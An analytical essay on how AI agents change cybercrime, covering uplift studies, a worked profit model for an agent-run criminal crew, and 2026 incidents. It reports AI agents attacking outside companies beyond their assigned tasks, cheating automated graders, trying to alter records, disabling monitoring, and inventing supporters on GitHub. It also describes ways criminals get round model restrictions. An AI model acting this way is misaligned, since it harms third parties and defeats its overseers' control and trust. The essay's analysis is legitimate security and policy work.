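Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that ready-made hacking tools have long let people attack systems they don't understand, and that AI adds many more such people. Schneier thinks long training also teaches professionals a code of conduct, so people who gain the ability without the training are less likely to hold back.

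The best evidence comes from RAND, a US research institute, which ran two studies using the same hacking puzzles. In the first, people had eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, given the puzzles in April 2026, solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running it used no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The puzzles had no defenders, so the results show that a novice can now find and exploit a weakness, but not that a novice can do so without being caught.

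Others think that people with some skill gain the most. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the US think tank CSIS, says that beginners often can't recognise a model's mistakes. This was a good objection to chatbots, but it is weaker for agents, which run their own code and can detect when it fails. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users differed from the rest in how well they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill.

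### A worked example

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that a ten-person criminal crew working by hand could attempt about 150 break-ins at small companies a year and succeed in perhaps a quarter of them. If each person costs $60,000 a year, an attempt costs $4,000 and a success costs $16,000, so victims who would bring in less than $16,000 aren't worth attacking.

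Now suppose the crew uses agents, each attempt costs $168, the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range, and one attempt in ten succeeds, as it did for criminals using Cairn. A success then costs $1,680, so victims worth between $1,680 and $16,000 become worth attacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that analysts at the credit-rating company Moody's also expect this. The two assumptions come from different settings, since AISI tested a stronger model with its safeguards off, whereas the criminals attacked real companies.

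If each victim brings in $10,000 and the crew makes 1,000 attempts a year, the agents cost $168,000 and the 100 successes bring in $1 million. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly profit before staff costs |
| --- | --- |
| None | $832,000 |
| Cost per attempt halves | $916,000 |
| Number of targets doubles | $1,664,000 |
| Success rate doubles to 20% | $1,832,000 |
| Success rate falls to 1% | A loss of $68,000 |

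The price of an attempt affects the crew's profit least. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype that used about $0.70 of computing per run, and even free agents would raise the profit by only a fifth. Profit depends most on the success rate, and the crew loses money if that rate is below about 1.7%. The success rate is also the least certain number, since Astra succeeded in every completed run on an undefended range, while knaithe's agent never broke into anything.

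The figures in the table also hold only if someone can deal with 100 victims. Suppose reading the stolen data, negotiating and moving the money takes five working days per victim. A lone operator working 240 days a year could then handle 48 victims, and agents would need 480 attempts to compromise that many. Attacking more targets would add no profit, and a higher success rate would save only some computing costs. Halving the time spent on each victim would double the profit.

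Supply-chain attacks can be profitable even at a low success rate because one success can reach thousands of victims. If control of a popular package were worth $1 million to an attacker, attempts costing $168 each would break even with one success in about 6,000. But only a limited number of packages are that valuable, and nobody could make thousands of attempts on their maintainers without someone reporting it.

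### Too many victims already

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl doubt that a large increase in new software flaws would lead to many more ransomware victims. They argue that criminals were never short of victims. Ransomware became a big business in the late 2010s mainly because gangs switched from individuals to organisations that could afford large ransoms, divided the work among specialists and took payment in cryptocurrency. Their technical methods were mostly about a decade old. When the Cl0p gang used a flaw in MOVEit to take data from over a thousand victims at once, it seems to have struggled to handle so many.

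They expect AI to help more with the stolen data. Gangs often copy whole databases and then lack the time, knowledge or English to find what is valuable in them. A gang called FulcrumSec has already used a language model to look for leverage while negotiating with a victim. In March 2026 a criminal marketplace opened to make more money from data stolen in earlier attacks.

This is a strong reply to the claim that more flaws mean more victims, but a much weaker one to the claim that agents relieve a shortage of labour, because it places the shortage at a later stage, where agents have already done some of the work. GTG-1002's agents sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, and OpenAI's agents worked out which systems their stolen credentials opened. In the worked example, this kind of help gave a busy operator the biggest gain.

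Criminals can also pass victims on to others. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time groups that break in take to hand over access to another group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This suggests that software now often does the handover. TeamPCP also gave stolen credentials to other gangs, so the limit of 48 victims is less firm than it appears.

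Accounts of the same attack can differ on how much people still do. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports the security company Sysdig's view that in the JadePuffer ransomware attack, one hacker's agents wrote exploits, stole data and negotiated with the victim. Lyne and MacColl stress that a person still chose the targets, built the infrastructure and supervised every stage. Both descriptions fit the second or third step of the scale of human involvement.

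### Scripts, passwords and careless mistakes

Another objection is that attackers don't need agents. Scripts spread the Shai-Hulud worms, and most of the large supply-chain attacks of 2025 and 2026 began with a stolen credential, a deceived maintainer or a badly configured pipeline. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on Mandiant's investigations in 2025, says the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures and that AI didn't directly cause that year's breaches.

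Figures on how breaches begin support this objection less than one might expect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that in the 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, 31% of breaches began with someone exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in nearly two decades. Mandiant's figures are similar, with exploits at 32% and stolen credentials at 9%.

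Looking only at how attackers first get in understates the role of stolen credentials, which began only 13% of breaches but played a part in 39%. Passwork, which sells password software, quotes these figures from Verizon. Many of the exploited flaws were old ones that victims had not patched. Verizon's researchers blame the rise more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

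These figures cover all kinds of breaches and largely predate the strongest agents. They support the view that carelessness explains most break-ins, but agents can exploit carelessness too. CL-STA-1238's agents mostly used weak passwords and old bugs. Agents can search thousands of pipelines for a badly configured one, or try every leaked key, with little human effort, whereas people did this tedious work slowly.

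### Whether the attacks were new

CodeAnt AI, which sells code-review software, argues in *An AI Published Real Malware to PyPI* (2026) that Mythos 5's attack through PyPI "would have worked exactly the same way if a human had typed it". The attack exploited the fact that installing a package can run its code, as it has for about two decades. Ross McKerchar of Sophos agrees that the controls that stop a human attacker also stop an agent, but in the same article describes the model's own choice of a supply-chain attack under the heading "The new part".

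Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher who used to work at METR, argues most directly that the attacks are new. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents hacked a private company. Here’s why it matters* (2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack "an AI hacking something, not humans hacking with AI help". On this view, the important change is that a person no longer has to decide to attack.

Both sides can be right. A company that installs a malicious package suffers the same harm whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the same precautions help. But investigators also ask who would want to attack and why, and the RubyGems investigators got this wrong for four months because they assumed a human motive. The threat of prison keeps some people from hacking, but it has no effect on an agent and can only make the agent's developer more careful.

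Some of the agents' choices were less prompted than others. Mythos 5 may have followed a planted clue. The RubyGems case is better evidence that agents make such choices unprompted, because OpenAI had asked only for spreadsheets and reports.

There had also been warnings. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points out that the ExploitGym paper, published in May, had already recorded agents ignoring the flaw they were supposed to use. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that study, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through different flaws. Chan adds that by May METR had listed 44 cases of agents inside AI companies knowingly overstepping their instructions. Using the wrong flaw in a practice program is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but after these reports it was hardly surprising that agents would look outside their assigned task.

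### The missing safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic stress that their models attacked outsiders while running without the safeguards that protect the public, and say those safeguards would have caught or blocked much of the activity. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has rerun ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product. In these preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to attack systems outside the task.

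The companies tested this themselves, after they knew what to look for, but a large effect is plausible. Even so, a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough, since it would have cut the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face to about seven. The real effect is hard to predict because many agents joined only after reading other agents' messages, but only one agent was needed to upload the first malicious dataset.

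The argument also has a gap, because companies switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do, so the safeguards on a public product don't restrict a model under test. Monitoring can also fail. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to disable it.

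Safeguards on public products work best against criminals who have no alternative. Schneier thinks they can't work for long, because people can run open-weight models at home without filters. He also claims that these models are as good as the leading closed ones, but test scores don't support that for the hardest work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, up from 24% for the previous best open model. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. But a model that scores 32% may be good enough for trying old bugs and weak passwords.

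The closed models' lead on hacking tasks has also shrunk, from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Moody's, which cites these estimates from AISI, adds that high computing costs and restricted access to the best models still limit large campaigns, and that no criminal group is publicly known to have run one on the scale of OpenAI's accident. So safeguards probably delay attackers, perhaps by half a year for each new level of ability.

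Criminals have other ways around the restrictions on AI models. GTG-1002's operators deceived Claude about the purpose of their work, and attackers have used ARTEX agents to steal credentials for AI models. Underground markets sell models with their restrictions removed, according to Axios. CSIS describes one that costs as little as $300 and often produces faulty code.

Filters also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to help them. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concludes that defenders need strong models they can run themselves, and that the US should therefore have better open models. Criminals could download those models too, so safeguards would delay them for less time.

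### Noise and patience

Most of the agents' attacks were short and conspicuous. OpenAI's agents crashed the server they depended on, and PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour. Jia Tan, by contrast, spent more than two years on xz Utils. *M-Trends 2026* reports that intruders' median time inside networks before detection rose in 2025, partly because human espionage groups favoured quiet, long-term access.

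One explanation is that the agents had no reason to hide. Their task was to get a flag or a file before their budget ran out, and nobody had told them that being noticed by the victim would count as failure. OpenAI's report supports this. Its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their cheating to fool the automatic grader, but the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

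The same report gives some support to the other explanation, that agents are bad at hiding. OpenAI saw agents try to alter records of their actions, but they never changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and they wrote openly about their deception in their reasoning. Mythos 5 also had a reason to hide on GitHub, where it edited its posts and invented supporters, but the maintainer still refused its code. Irregular's tests also support this explanation, since the newest models had barely improved at evasion.

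The public record also overrepresents noisy attacks, because quiet ones may never enter it. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for weeks before outsiders worked out what they were. Neither case involved much skill at hiding, but the victims weren't looking.

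The lack of a reason probably explains why these attacks were so careless, but an agent with a reason might still be unable to do what Jia Tan did. Nobody has reported an agent keeping up a false identity for months. If one could, waiting would require very little of its operator, who could run many identities at once.

### Finding the flaws first

The hopeful argument is that defenders have the same models and can use them before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. The company said progress no longer depended on finding flaws but on how quickly people could check, report and repair them.

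That proved to be a severe limit. Five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 202 findings as fixed, 0.8% of the total. Fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it odd that almost nothing had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

Large companies have released fixes much faster. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. But a fix protects only those who install it, and once it is public, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw.

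The evidence suggests that organisations install fixes slowly. Using data from February 2026, Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to repair flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. *Security Stagflation*, from the security-standards nonprofit CIS, cites Verizon's finding that the time to fully repair a serious flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, while the typical organisation faced about 50% more such flaws. *M-Trends 2026* estimates that attackers begin exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its fix is released.

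So far this hasn't led to disaster. By November, people had publicly listed more than 84,000 flaws in 2026, up from about 45,000 in all of 2025. CISA's count of flaws that hackers had actually used rose much less, from 245 to 283, though NDTV warns that evidence of attacks often takes months to appear. VulnCheck's broader count is 1,363 exploited flaws out of 100,000, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026).

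In the same Reuters report, Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official who is now a venture capitalist, calls AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers. That may be true of well-staffed companies, but it is harder to believe of a volunteer maintainer who receives hundreds of flaw reports. CIS notes that some programmes for reporting flaws have closed because they couldn't cope.

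The argument is weaker still for supply-chain attacks. Finding flaws doesn't protect a maintainer who falls for a fake video meeting, as happened at axios. It also doesn't help if nobody acts on the findings, as at Trivy, where a scanner had flagged the faulty pipeline three months before the attack.

### Who answers for an unintended attack

When a person tells an agent to attack, responsibility is fairly clear. A White House order directs US prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, and in principle it is no defence that software carried out most of the attack. Responsibility is harder to assign on the fourth step of the scale, where nobody intended an attack.

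The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires prosecutors to show that someone knowingly or intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the summer's events, they would read like an indictment that included a confession (CyberScoop, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he wouldn't consider charges under the law as it stands.

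The authorities have also been cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. Neither statement covers a company that was merely careless.

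Carelessness might still be enough for some claims. Ballard Spahr's lawyers say a company could be exposed under the part of the hacking law that covers reckless damage if it deliberately disabled safeguards and left a connection to the outside. The law also lets victims sue. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when a program acts by itself, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). An appeals court ruled in August that Amazon was unlikely to win a hacking claim against the AI company Perplexity, but Perplexity's agents were acting for human users.

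A developer's liability depends largely on what it could have foreseen. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that later companies would find this harder. The ExploitGym paper and OpenAI's own alerts in June make it harder even for OpenAI to claim surprise. A civil court may also need less evidence than a criminal one. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, compares the problem to a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software.

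Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said in the summer it wouldn't take legal action for the time being. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has reported.

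Neither of California's claims requires proof that OpenAI intended an attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. California wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, the profits from the alleged misconduct and court-ordered changes to how OpenAI works. No court has ruled on the claims yet.
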